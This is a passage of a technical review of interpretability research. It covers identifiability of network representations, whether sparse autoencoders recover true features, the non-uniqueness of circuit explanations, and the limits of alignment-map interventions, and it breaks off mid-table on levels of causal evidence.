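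Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They trained classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two runs had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. In one run the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The runs' predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the result shows that equally good models can have different representations but doesn't show this for models with nearly identical predictions. Using only two dimensions also forces the ten classes into some order around a circle, a constraint that a language model with hundreds of dimensions doesn't have.

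Two models must have similar representations if their predictions are close under a stricter distance. For each class, the first part of this distance divides each model's log probabilities by the standard deviation of that class's log odds against a reference class. It then measures how much the difference between the two models varies across inputs, and takes the largest result over the classes. A second part does the same across classes for each chosen input, and two minor terms make the measure a proper distance. Because the measure compares log probabilities directly, disagreements about unlikely classes still count.

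If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε. Dissimilarity is 0 for representations related by the kind of linear map in the earlier proof and 1 for uncorrelated ones. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 runs were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to limit their dissimilarity. In simulations, wider networks were closer together by this distance and had more similar representations, even where the bound was uninformative.

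Applying the theorem to a language model would require comparing log probabilities for almost the whole vocabulary, including tokens that hardly ever follow a given text. The next token in a text is less certain than the label of a photograph, so good predictions constrain more of the log odds. But most tokens are still implausible after most texts, so many of the log odds remain loosely constrained.

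### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers often study layers well before the last one. In their 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues treated the identifiability of such layers as a largely open question. Nelson and colleagues proved an identifiability result for these layers that depends on how much the later layers distort distances.

Suppose two runs produce the same outputs, and in each run the later layers change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, whether stretching or shrinking them. Going from one run's earlier layer up to the shared output, and back down into the other run's earlier layer, then changes distances by at most (1 + L)². A map that nearly preserves distances must be close to one that preserves them exactly, which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a shift. The two representations therefore agree up to such a map, with an error of at most

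ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between any two points in the representation and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The constant c makes this bound very weak. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so a 1% distortion gives an error bound of 2.7Δ, which is larger than the whole representation. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1Δ would require a distortion of less than about 0.0014%.

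Language models also fit the assumptions poorly. The proof requires both runs to have exactly the same outputs, but two models with equal predictions can have last layers that differ by a linear map, which may stretch distances. In the "cat" and "dog" example, the two last layers are not rotations of each other. If we treat the log probabilities as the outputs instead, the final step from f(x) to the log probabilities must preserve distances too. The theorem also assumes that the later layers never merge two different representations, and that the representations fill a convex region without gaps. The last assumption fails because a model with a limited context can read only finitely many texts, so its representations are separate points.

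In tests with small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, runs agreed more closely when the decoder distorted distances less, as the theorem predicts. This held even though the autoencoders didn't reconstruct the digits perfectly.

### Choosing the same coordinates

Nelson and colleagues propose a way to give the same coordinates to runs whose representations agree up to a linear map. The method first transforms each run's representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then uses linear ICA to find the least Gaussian coordinates. If this procedure has a clear best solution, two runs that nearly agree up to a linear map will end up with nearly the same coordinates, apart from order and sign. The coordinates don't have to be true factors for this to work.

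They compared pairs of separately trained models, including two runs of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The masked autoencoders in the table learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier. The numbers are average distances between matched points, as a fraction of the largest distance within the representation.

| Pair of models | Matching coordinates directly | Matching after ICA | Best rotation and scaling | Best linear map |
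|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The methods in the last two columns use both models to find the best fit, while ICA uses only one at a time. ICA achieved 59% of the best rotation's improvement for the first pair of autoencoders, but only 25% for Pythia.

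The linear alignment of the language models has an error of 0.131, about three times the autoencoders' error. Nelson and colleagues call this alignment excellent, but the error is hard to judge without knowing the error for unrelated models. The Pythia comparison also used the last layer and the models' own training data, so it doesn't test the theorem about earlier layers.

With stronger assumptions, ICA should also recover the true factors. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the data perfectly. One score measures how well each coordinate tracks a single factor. ICA raised it from 0.34 to 0.79 on simple rendered shapes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a real robot. The team used the true factors to choose the training settings, which isn't possible for text.

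### Are the shared features true?

The results about language models so far concern only the text itself. The derivation for the last layer shows that Lᵀf(x) is a list of log odds between tokens, so the information that good models share is about which tokens are likely to come next. Connecting that information to hidden causes requires a theory of how those causes produce text.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer such a theory. They assume that a set of discrete concepts c, such as topic and sentiment, generates both the text so far and the next token. Once the concepts are known, the earlier text gives no further information about the next token. It follows from Bayes' rule that, for any combination of concepts c,

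log p(y|x) = log p(y|c) + log p(c|x) − log p(c|x, y).

Averaging over c with weights p(c|y), and subtracting the same expression for the reference token 0, gives

f(x)·(u_y − u₀) = Σ [p(c|y) − p(c|0)] log p(c|x) + constant − remainder,

where the sum runs over all combinations of concepts. The left side is the log odds from the earlier proof, so the same matrix inversion gives

f(x) ≈ A·log p(c|x) + b,

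where log p(c|x) now stands for the list of log probabilities of every combination of concepts, given the text. If two texts differ only in one yes-or-no concept and make their concepts nearly certain, their representations differ along a direction that belongs to that concept. This would explain why "king" minus "queen" resembles "man" minus "woman".

The remainder contains log p(c|x, y) and is negligible only under strong conditions. The text and the next token together must determine the concepts almost completely, with a probability of error ε near zero. The tokens used in the proof must also imply almost the same distribution over concepts, with differences that are small compared with 1/|log ε|, which is 0.22 at ε = 0.01. If the topic is sport 90% of the time given "goal" but only 10% of the time given "vote", the difference is 0.8, which is far too large. But the differences p(c|y)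 − p(c|0) also connect the representation to the concepts in the main term. Making them small therefore reduces the signal along with the error, so the approximation is much less informative than it looks.

Even if the formula held exactly, it generally wouldn't let anyone recover the concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, and a representation with 4,096 dimensions can't determine that many separate log probabilities. The formula is therefore weaker than linear identifiability, which requires an invertible map. Recovery is easier if the concepts are independent given the text, because the log probability of a combination is then a sum with one term per concept.

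Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory with pairs of words or texts that differ in one of 27 concepts. For each concept, they compared the average direction between the pairs with the weights of a linear classifier trained on the same pairs. In models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families, each classifier mostly matched its own concept's direction and not the others. This result is consistent with the theory, but it would be likely even if the theory were false. A classifier trained to separate pairs tends to point along the difference between them, whatever causes that difference, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

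A more basic difficulty is that the text doesn't determine what the concepts are. After the word "Barack", the next token is probably "Obama", whatever the topic or sentiment. For the theory to allow this, the concepts have to include the fact that the last word was "Barack". Defining c as the entire text so far would always make the next token independent of x given c. The assumption of hidden concepts therefore doesn't favor concepts that people would recognize. Topic and sentiment might generate a text, but so might a finer set of concepts or a blend of topic and sentiment, and the probability of each sentence could be the same under all three.

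For text, "true factor" can thus mean at least two things. One is a regularity in the text itself, such as whether "yes" would follow a question about the language of a passage. Marconato and colleagues define their linear properties this way, without assuming hidden variables, and models with the same predictions must agree about such regularities. Another is a cause of the text, such as what the writer believed or what happened, which predictions alone may not determine. If most of the training text repeats a misconception, models that predict that text well will all give the misconception high probability. They may also share a linear feature that tracks it, but their agreement is not evidence that the misconception is true.

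## Do sparse autoencoders find the true features of a network?

Two language models can make the same predictions but arrange information differently in their coordinates. Interpretability researchers therefore generally train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and label its dictionary entries instead of the network's own coordinates. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The labels are more useful if the entries are features that the first network really uses, rather than just one of many ways to divide up its activations. SAEs can find such features in artificial data that suit them. Under somewhat more realistic conditions, they miss many or most of the features, and the usual measures of quality often fail to detect this.

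### Superposition and the training objective

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. An activation is then

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where the fⱼ are the directions and most of the strengths aⱼ are zero. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If 16,384 features point in random directions, two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. Projecting the activation onto one feature's direction then gives that feature's strength plus some interference from the others. With 34 other features active at strength 1, the interference has a typical size of √(34/768), or 0.21, so it is easy to tell whether the feature is present. With 340 it would be 0.67, and errors would be common.

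For an SAE, "true features" means these directions. The network may have blended the factors behind its data, so finding every direction would not show whether the directions match those factors.

An SAE's encoder turns x into a code z, a long list of mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, called atoms. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective as the average of

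‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes codes with many or large entries. Other designs limit the number of active atoms directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of each code and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK applies the limit on average across a batch of inputs. In all these designs, training optimizes only reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers hope the true features give the sparsest accurate reconstruction of the activations, so that training will find them.

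### One dictionary, two codes

Statisticians call the problem of finding D and the sparse codes from data alone dictionary learning. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues treat the SAE as an estimator for this problem and ask when two training runs must agree. Runs can agree about the atoms and still disagree about which atoms are active. Four atoms in a plane are enough to show this:

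d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89).

If at most two atoms can be active, the activation (1, 1) can be written as either d₁ + d₂ or 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄. Two encoders with identical dictionaries and perfect reconstruction could therefore have no active atoms in common for this activation.

Theorem 3.2 extends this example to larger k. The proof only shows that such a dictionary exists, and the dictionary is extreme, because all its atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40 and 768-dimensional activations, it could reconstruct only activations close to a 40-dimensional subspace. The theorem shows only that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, although the paper's abstract suggests it also shows that training runs are likely to disagree.

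A condition called the restricted isometry property rules such cases out. It requires that, for any vector v with few nonzero entries,

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖².

Suppose two sparse codes z and z′ reconstruct the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and setting v = z − z′ in the left inequality gives (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² ≤ 0, so the codes must be equal if δ is below 1. If each code reconstructs the activation only to within a distance e, the codes can differ by at most 2e/√(1 − δ). The four atoms in the plane fail the condition because a combination of them with nonzero coefficients, d₁ + d₂ − 0.75d₃ − 0.75d₄, equals zero.

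Nobody can check this condition in full for a real dictionary, because 4,096 atoms form more than 10⁹⁶ sets of 40. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for atoms that are active in some pair of actual inputs, and call this weaker version the approximate restricted isometry property. As a result, their guarantee covers only the training distribution and may not hold for unusual inputs.

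The guarantee, Theorem 3.6, also needs the features to occur in varied combinations. For every atom, two inputs must share that atom and no other. For every pair of atoms, there must be two inputs that share no atoms, one containing the first atom of the pair and the other the second. The strengths of atoms that are active together must also vary freely, without a formula tying them to one another. Two SAEs that meet these conditions have the same atoms and codes up to order and sign, with an error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalizing the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that their original condition on the strengths was too weak and replaced it.

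### Stability in practice

Training the same SAE with different random seeds often produces different sets of features. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that such runs shared only about 30% of their features, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026).

Nelson and colleagues added three changes to the TopK design one at a time. AbsTopK keeps the entries that are largest in absolute value, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. Their identifiable SAE, or iSAE, adds a penalty on atoms that violate the approximate restricted isometry property. A third version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps.

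The experiments compared runs on artificial activations built from 4,096 known atoms, on the language model Pythia-160M, and on the image model DINOv2. They measured the overlap between two runs by matching their atoms, then dividing the number of atoms active in both codes by the number active in either.

| SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia | Overlap, DINOv2 | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
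|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.148 |

With 40 active atoms per code, an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 atoms, and 0.63 means they share about 31. On Pythia, the whole gain came from allowing negative entries, and adding the penalty reduced that gain, though the penalty helped somewhat on DINOv2. The multistep encoder made runs agree almost perfectly on artificial data, but it gave the lowest overlap on both real models despite having the best reconstruction.

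The artificial data also favored the new designs, because about half of the true strengths were negative and a TopK SAE needs two atoms to represent a feature whose strength can be positive or negative. Researchers disagree about whether features in language models have meaningful negative strengths. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) assume in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that they don't, because the opposite of a feature's direction would often represent an entirely different concept.

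Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of training. The theorem's conditions may also not hold. The SAEs leave out 15% to 18% of the squared length of Pythia's activations, far from the zero error at which agreement becomes exact. The penalty reduces an average violation of the isometry condition, while the theorem depends on the worst violation.

### Conditions for recovering the truth

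Two theoretical studies from 2025 go beyond agreement between runs. They analyze when an SAE finds the true features, under the assumption that these features generate the activations.

Chen and colleagues assume that each activation contains a small, fixed number of features, that the features point in nearly perpendicular directions, and that no two features occur together often. For n features, the share of one feature's occurrences that also contain another must stay well below 1/√n. With 16,384 features, this threshold is 1/128, or about 0.8%. If these assumptions hold, any other set of features that explains the data and meets the same conditions must either match the true set or split its features into finer ones. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the threshold of 1/16.

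They also proved that a simplified training method finds every feature if the SAE is wide enough, its units are active at a suitable rate, and no feature is much rarer or weaker than the rest. With three equally strong features per input and units that are active on 1% of inputs, the proof requires about a million units per feature. In simulations, about three per feature were enough. Units that had already learned a feature kept others from learning it again, which the proof doesn't account for.

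A practical version of the method, tested on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned more consistent features across seeds than TopK did. But SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty learned even more consistent features in three of four comparisons.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that SAEs recover the true features under extreme sparsity, where almost every input contains at most one feature. It also shows how recovery can fail when features occur together. If two features point in opposite directions, like the overextended arm and the failed lamp in the earlier example, strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 leave only 0.2 in the activation. The SAE then assigns 0.2 to the first feature and nothing to the second. No method could recover the original strengths from that activation alone, so some failures of recovery are due to how the network stores its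 features.

Real activations seem far from meeting either set of conditions. Nelson and colleagues allowed 40 active atoms per input, and Korznikov and colleagues allowed between 80 and 320. They chose these limits rather than measuring how many true features are active, but sparser codes generally reconstruct activations less accurately. Many concepts also occur together much more than 0.8% of the time; for example, every text about a golden retriever is also about a dog.

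### Absorption, splitting and the wrong sparsity

When features depend on one another in this way, the wrong dictionary can be the better solution. Suppose a network that controls the robot arm has a "fault" feature with direction (1, 0) and an "overextension" feature with direction (0, 1). Overextension is a kind of fault, so an overextended arm produces the activation (1, 1), while any other fault produces (1, 0).

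With the true directions as atoms, the code for an overextended arm has two entries of 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the second atom is instead (0.71, 0.71), a single entry of 1.41 reconstructs the same activation, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The penalty for other faults stays the same. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, in which the "fault" atom is active for every fault except overextension. Researchers call this feature absorption. The "fault" atom would work perfectly in tests on broken lamps and jammed motors, so those tests would not reveal that it misses overextension.

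The theorems avoid absorption only by excluding hierarchies. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires inputs whose only common feature is overextension, but any two inputs that share overextension also share a fault. Overextension therefore occurs with a fault 100% of the time, while Chen and colleagues need the rate of co-occurrence to be small.

Feature splitting happens when a larger SAE replaces one broad atom with several narrow ones. For example, "fault" might become "arm fault" and "lamp fault". Chen and colleagues count this as recovery, because a weighted sum of the narrow atoms reproduces the original direction. But the researcher chooses the SAE's size, so what appears as one feature depends partly on that choice.

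An SAE can also learn atoms that mix features if it is allowed too few active atoms per input. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and that 40% of inputs contain only A, 40% only B, and 20% both. An SAE has two atoms but may use just one per input. If its atoms match the true directions, it misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.2. Tilting the atom for A 22.5° towards B lowers the error to 0.117, which is the lowest possible, so the optimal SAE has an atom that mixes A and B.

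Allowing two active atoms removes the reason to mix features, but in this small example it also removes the constraint that could identify them. If codes may be negative, any two different directions reconstruct every input exactly. Someone training an SAE on a real network doesn't know how many atoms should be active, and the number probably varies from input to input.

### Tests with known features

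Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of atoms and the right sparsity. The four kinds were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns an activation threshold for each atom) and Matryoshka (which also trains smaller portions of the dictionary to work on their own).

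When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic setting, the most common features occurred in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. An SAE can reconstruct well while missing so many features because the most common 8% account for about 55% of all occurrences and the rarer half for less than 1%. A feature for an unusual accident would probably be in the rarer half, so missing it would hardly affect the reconstruction error.

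This test has more active features per dimension than Gemma-2-2B, a language model from the same study (20 in 100 dimensions, compared with 160 in 2,304). That makes it harder than a test on a language model, but its features are independent, which makes it easier.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) added hierarchy and correlation between features. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and two thirds of them belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. The SAEs have only 4,096 atoms, on the assumption that language models also have more features than any SAE has atoms.

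The researchers treated each atom as a detector for the closest true feature and calculated its F1 score, which is high only if the detector has few false alarms and few misses. Matryoshka SAEs did best, averaging about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Since the features in this benchmark are directions, a failure of the superposition hypothesis can't explain the SAEs' errors.

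Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active atoms one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs improved at reconstruction but got worse at recovery, apparently because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between the feature directions.

Known features also let researchers test the evaluations themselves. Chanin used artificial activations to check three methods from SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE evaluations for language models. One of them, spurious correlation removal, measures how much deleting selected SAE features reduces a classifier's bias. A perfect SAE, with the true features as its atoms, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, scores on this evaluation and a related one fell over the course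 of training if the evaluator deleted 500 features.

Sparse probing, which predicts a label from a few SAE features, tracked true recovery much better, but its scores neared their maximum while recovery was still incomplete. With 16 features, probes on almost every trained SAE could detect a single true feature with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between atoms and their matched true features was only 0.56 to 0.79.

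### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with versions in which some parameters were kept at or near their random starting values. The frozen decoder keeps its atoms at their random starting directions. The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder directions and learns only the activation thresholds and the atoms. The soft-frozen decoder learns its atoms, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 atoms, about 160 of them active at a time. The editing test checks whether one fact about something, such as a city's country, can be changed without changing other facts.

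| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The features of the soft-frozen SAE were also about as easy to describe as those of the trained SAE. A language model given short descriptions of them predicted when they would be active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the trained SAE.

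Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is only roughly true. Their summary uses whichever baseline did best on each test. Across three layers of two language models, trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen atoms are also less random than they sound. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature perpendicular to that direction. The encoder can learn freely in both the soft-frozen and frozen-decoder SAEs, so a unit may detect a real feature even if its atom points mostly elsewhere. The comparison therefore shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that trained SAEs have learned true features, but it doesn't show that they have failed to do so. Korznikov and colleagues likewise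 present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that features don't have to be unique to be useful. Two runs may divide the same information differently, and several atoms together may identify a concept that no single atom does. Results from Nelson and colleagues fit this view. Their four designs differed greatly in stability but had almost identical sparse probing accuracy, between 0.906 and 0.909.

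This is a reasonable defense of using SAEs to sort texts or to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. It is weaker for the most common uses, since researchers label individual features and steer models with them, as Korznikov and colleagues point out. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that if someone already has labeled examples of a concept, an ordinary probe will detect it more reliably than an SAE.

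### Features that persist as SAEs grow

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the stronger claim that a unique set of features exists. They assume that every representation combines at most K of M features with positive strengths, and that the features' directions satisfy a version of the lower bound in the restricted isometry property. If the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can reproduce the representations exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer than M features would need at least 2K active features for some inputs.

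Real SAEs probably have far fewer atoms than the network has features, so a second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small. A dictionary with the right sparsity and close to the best possible reconstruction for its size recovers the most common features, and a larger one also recovers some rarer ones. A third theorem extends this result to hierarchies of features. The theory could explain why SAEs of different sizes learn different features, and it makes predictions that experiments could contradict.

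Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 atoms had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal components, the directions along which data vary most, overlapped by at most 15% and usually not at all.

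They also looked for known concepts in three hierarchies: word beginnings, places and species. SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 atoms were best at recovering every level. Some general features became harder to find as the SAE grew, as they would with feature splitting, and then returned at larger sizes.

The return of general features is the most informative result, because the theory predicted it and the usual account of splitting does not. The matches between sizes are weaker evidence, because SAEs of all sizes have the same training objective, which can lead them to the same errors, just as every run in the fault example could learn the same absorbed atom. The 70% figure doesn't contradict the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, since the two studies compared different kinds of SAE on different networks.

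The theory also requires an appropriate sparsity level, though simulations suggest it doesn't have to be exact. Nobody knows the right level for a real network, so a defender of the theory could blame a failed prediction on a poorly chosen level.

### Learning from differences

Another response is to give the SAE more information, as the methods for paired views do with images. Sparse shift autoencoders encode the difference between the activations for two related texts, rather than each activation separately. Features that are equally strong in both texts cancel out, so the differences can be sparse even when the activations are not. For example, two texts with 160 active features each might differ in only three. This brings the data closer to what the recovery theorems require.

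Suitable pairs can also prevent absorption. If two inputs both contain a fault but only one contains overextension, their activations differ by (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is the true direction for overextension. But if the second input contains no fault, the difference is (1, 1), the same mixture the ordinary SAE learned. The method therefore needs pairs in which the specific feature changes while the general one stays the same. Someone has to find or write these pairs, which is much easier for a concept people already have in mind than for one they hope the SAE will discover.

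## Can incompatible explanations of one network all pass the tests?

A dictionary of true features would not alone explain what a network computes. An explanation also has to identify the steps that turn features into an output, and where in the network each step happens. Researchers looking for such explanations often write about "the circuit" behind a behavior, as if there could be only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could try nearly every candidate explanation.

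### Thousands of ways to compute XOR

The networks had two inputs and two small hidden layers, and learned simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then tried to assign a logic gate to every neuron in each circuit. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps.

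One XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer contained 85 circuits that worked perfectly. Together, these circuits had 45,543 consistent gate assignments, an average of about 536 per circuit.

A single neuron from another XOR network helps to explain these numbers. To treat a neuron as a logic gate, the researchers choose a cut and count activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. This neuron's activations fall into three bands, so there are two places to cut:

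| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Value with the cut at −0.003 | Value with the cut at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Between the cuts | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | | NAND ("not both") | NOR ("neither") |

A neighboring neuron also has three bands. XOR is 1 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so the neuron could compute NAND while its neighbor computes NOR, or the reverse. Both explanations give the right output for all four inputs. The circuit has 24 such explanations in total, and the whole network has 114,230.

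Part of the ambiguity comes from requiring every neuron to be a logic gate. We could also describe this neuron as tracking how many inputs are 1, a description that fits both gates.

An intervention can also rule out one of the two explanations. Suppose we run the network on the inputs (0, 1), but set the neuron to the value it has for (1, 1). If the neuron computes NAND, its value changes from 1 to 0, and so should the output. If it computes NOR, its value is 0 for both pairs of inputs, so the output should stay at 1.

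The algorithm-first search, which uses swaps of this kind, called interchange interventions, left far fewer explanations. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four matched this network under every swap, and together they could be placed in it in 12 ways. The four formulas are similar, built from the same AND and OR steps with some negations moved or steps repeated. All 12 placements put AND, or its negation, in the same neuron, but they differ in which of two other neurons computes OR.

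As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement that passed every swap, and none had exactly one circuit explanation.

A task with two binary inputs puts few constraints on an explanation, because it has only four cases. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, so richer tasks may narrow the choice. But larger networks also contain more possible circuits. When Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

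### When the map does the work

In larger models, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often search for it with an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one or more of the new coordinates from one run to the other, converts back with φ⁻¹, and lets the network finish. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to maximize this accuracy.

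Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations or other linear maps, but the definition of a match doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without such a restriction, essentially any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs have different activations at every layer, that some setting of each layer produces each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

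In the extreme case, φ can work like a lookup table because every input has its own activations. It identifies the input, calculates the value of the algorithm's variable, and stores that value in one coordinate and everything else in the others. After a swap, the coordinates generally hold a combination that no real input produces, so φ⁻¹ can map it to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The swap test then succeeds because φ carries out the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

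The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times. With a flexible nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

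The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

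The explanation therefore depends heavily on the limit placed on the map. A match under a rotation supports the explanation only if the network stores the variable along a linear direction, which the swap test assumes but doesn't check. If the network stores the variable in a curved form, a rotation may miss it, while a map flexible enough to find it may also find variables that aren't there. Probes have the same problem, so researchers compare them with probes trained on random labels.

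Testing on new cases helps. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, as we would expect if it had memorized facts about particular names. But with familiar names, it did well on new sentences even in untrained models, so an ordinary held-out test isn't enough. The maps also failed to match one proposed algorithm in a task about comparing pairs of vectors. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% under every kind of map, probably because even the nonlinear ones weren't flexible enough.

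Restricting φ to linear maps doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose another direction controls whether the next verb is singular (−0.5) or plural (0.5). "The man next to the counter" has the values (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −0.5).

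Suppose we rotate these two directions by 45° and copy the coordinate (gender + number)/√2 from the woman's sentence to the man's. Converting back to the original coordinates gives (0, 0.5), so the model continues with "are" instead of "is". Gender seems to control the verb, although the gender neuron is connected to nothing. It only affected how far the swap moved the number coordinate. The same study found such false features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

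### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the quantity they want to know, the interventions they made, and the set of explanations that this evidence can't tell apart. They don't expect researchers to find a single true explanation every time. For the XOR neuron, the quantity is which gate it computes. Running the network normally leaves both NAND and NOR in the set, and the swap removes one of them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

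They distinguish three levels of causal evidence and illustrate them with a language model's refusal of harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around such refusals.

| Evidence | What the researcher does | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
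| Intervention | Replaces the activations and measures how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism for refusal, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
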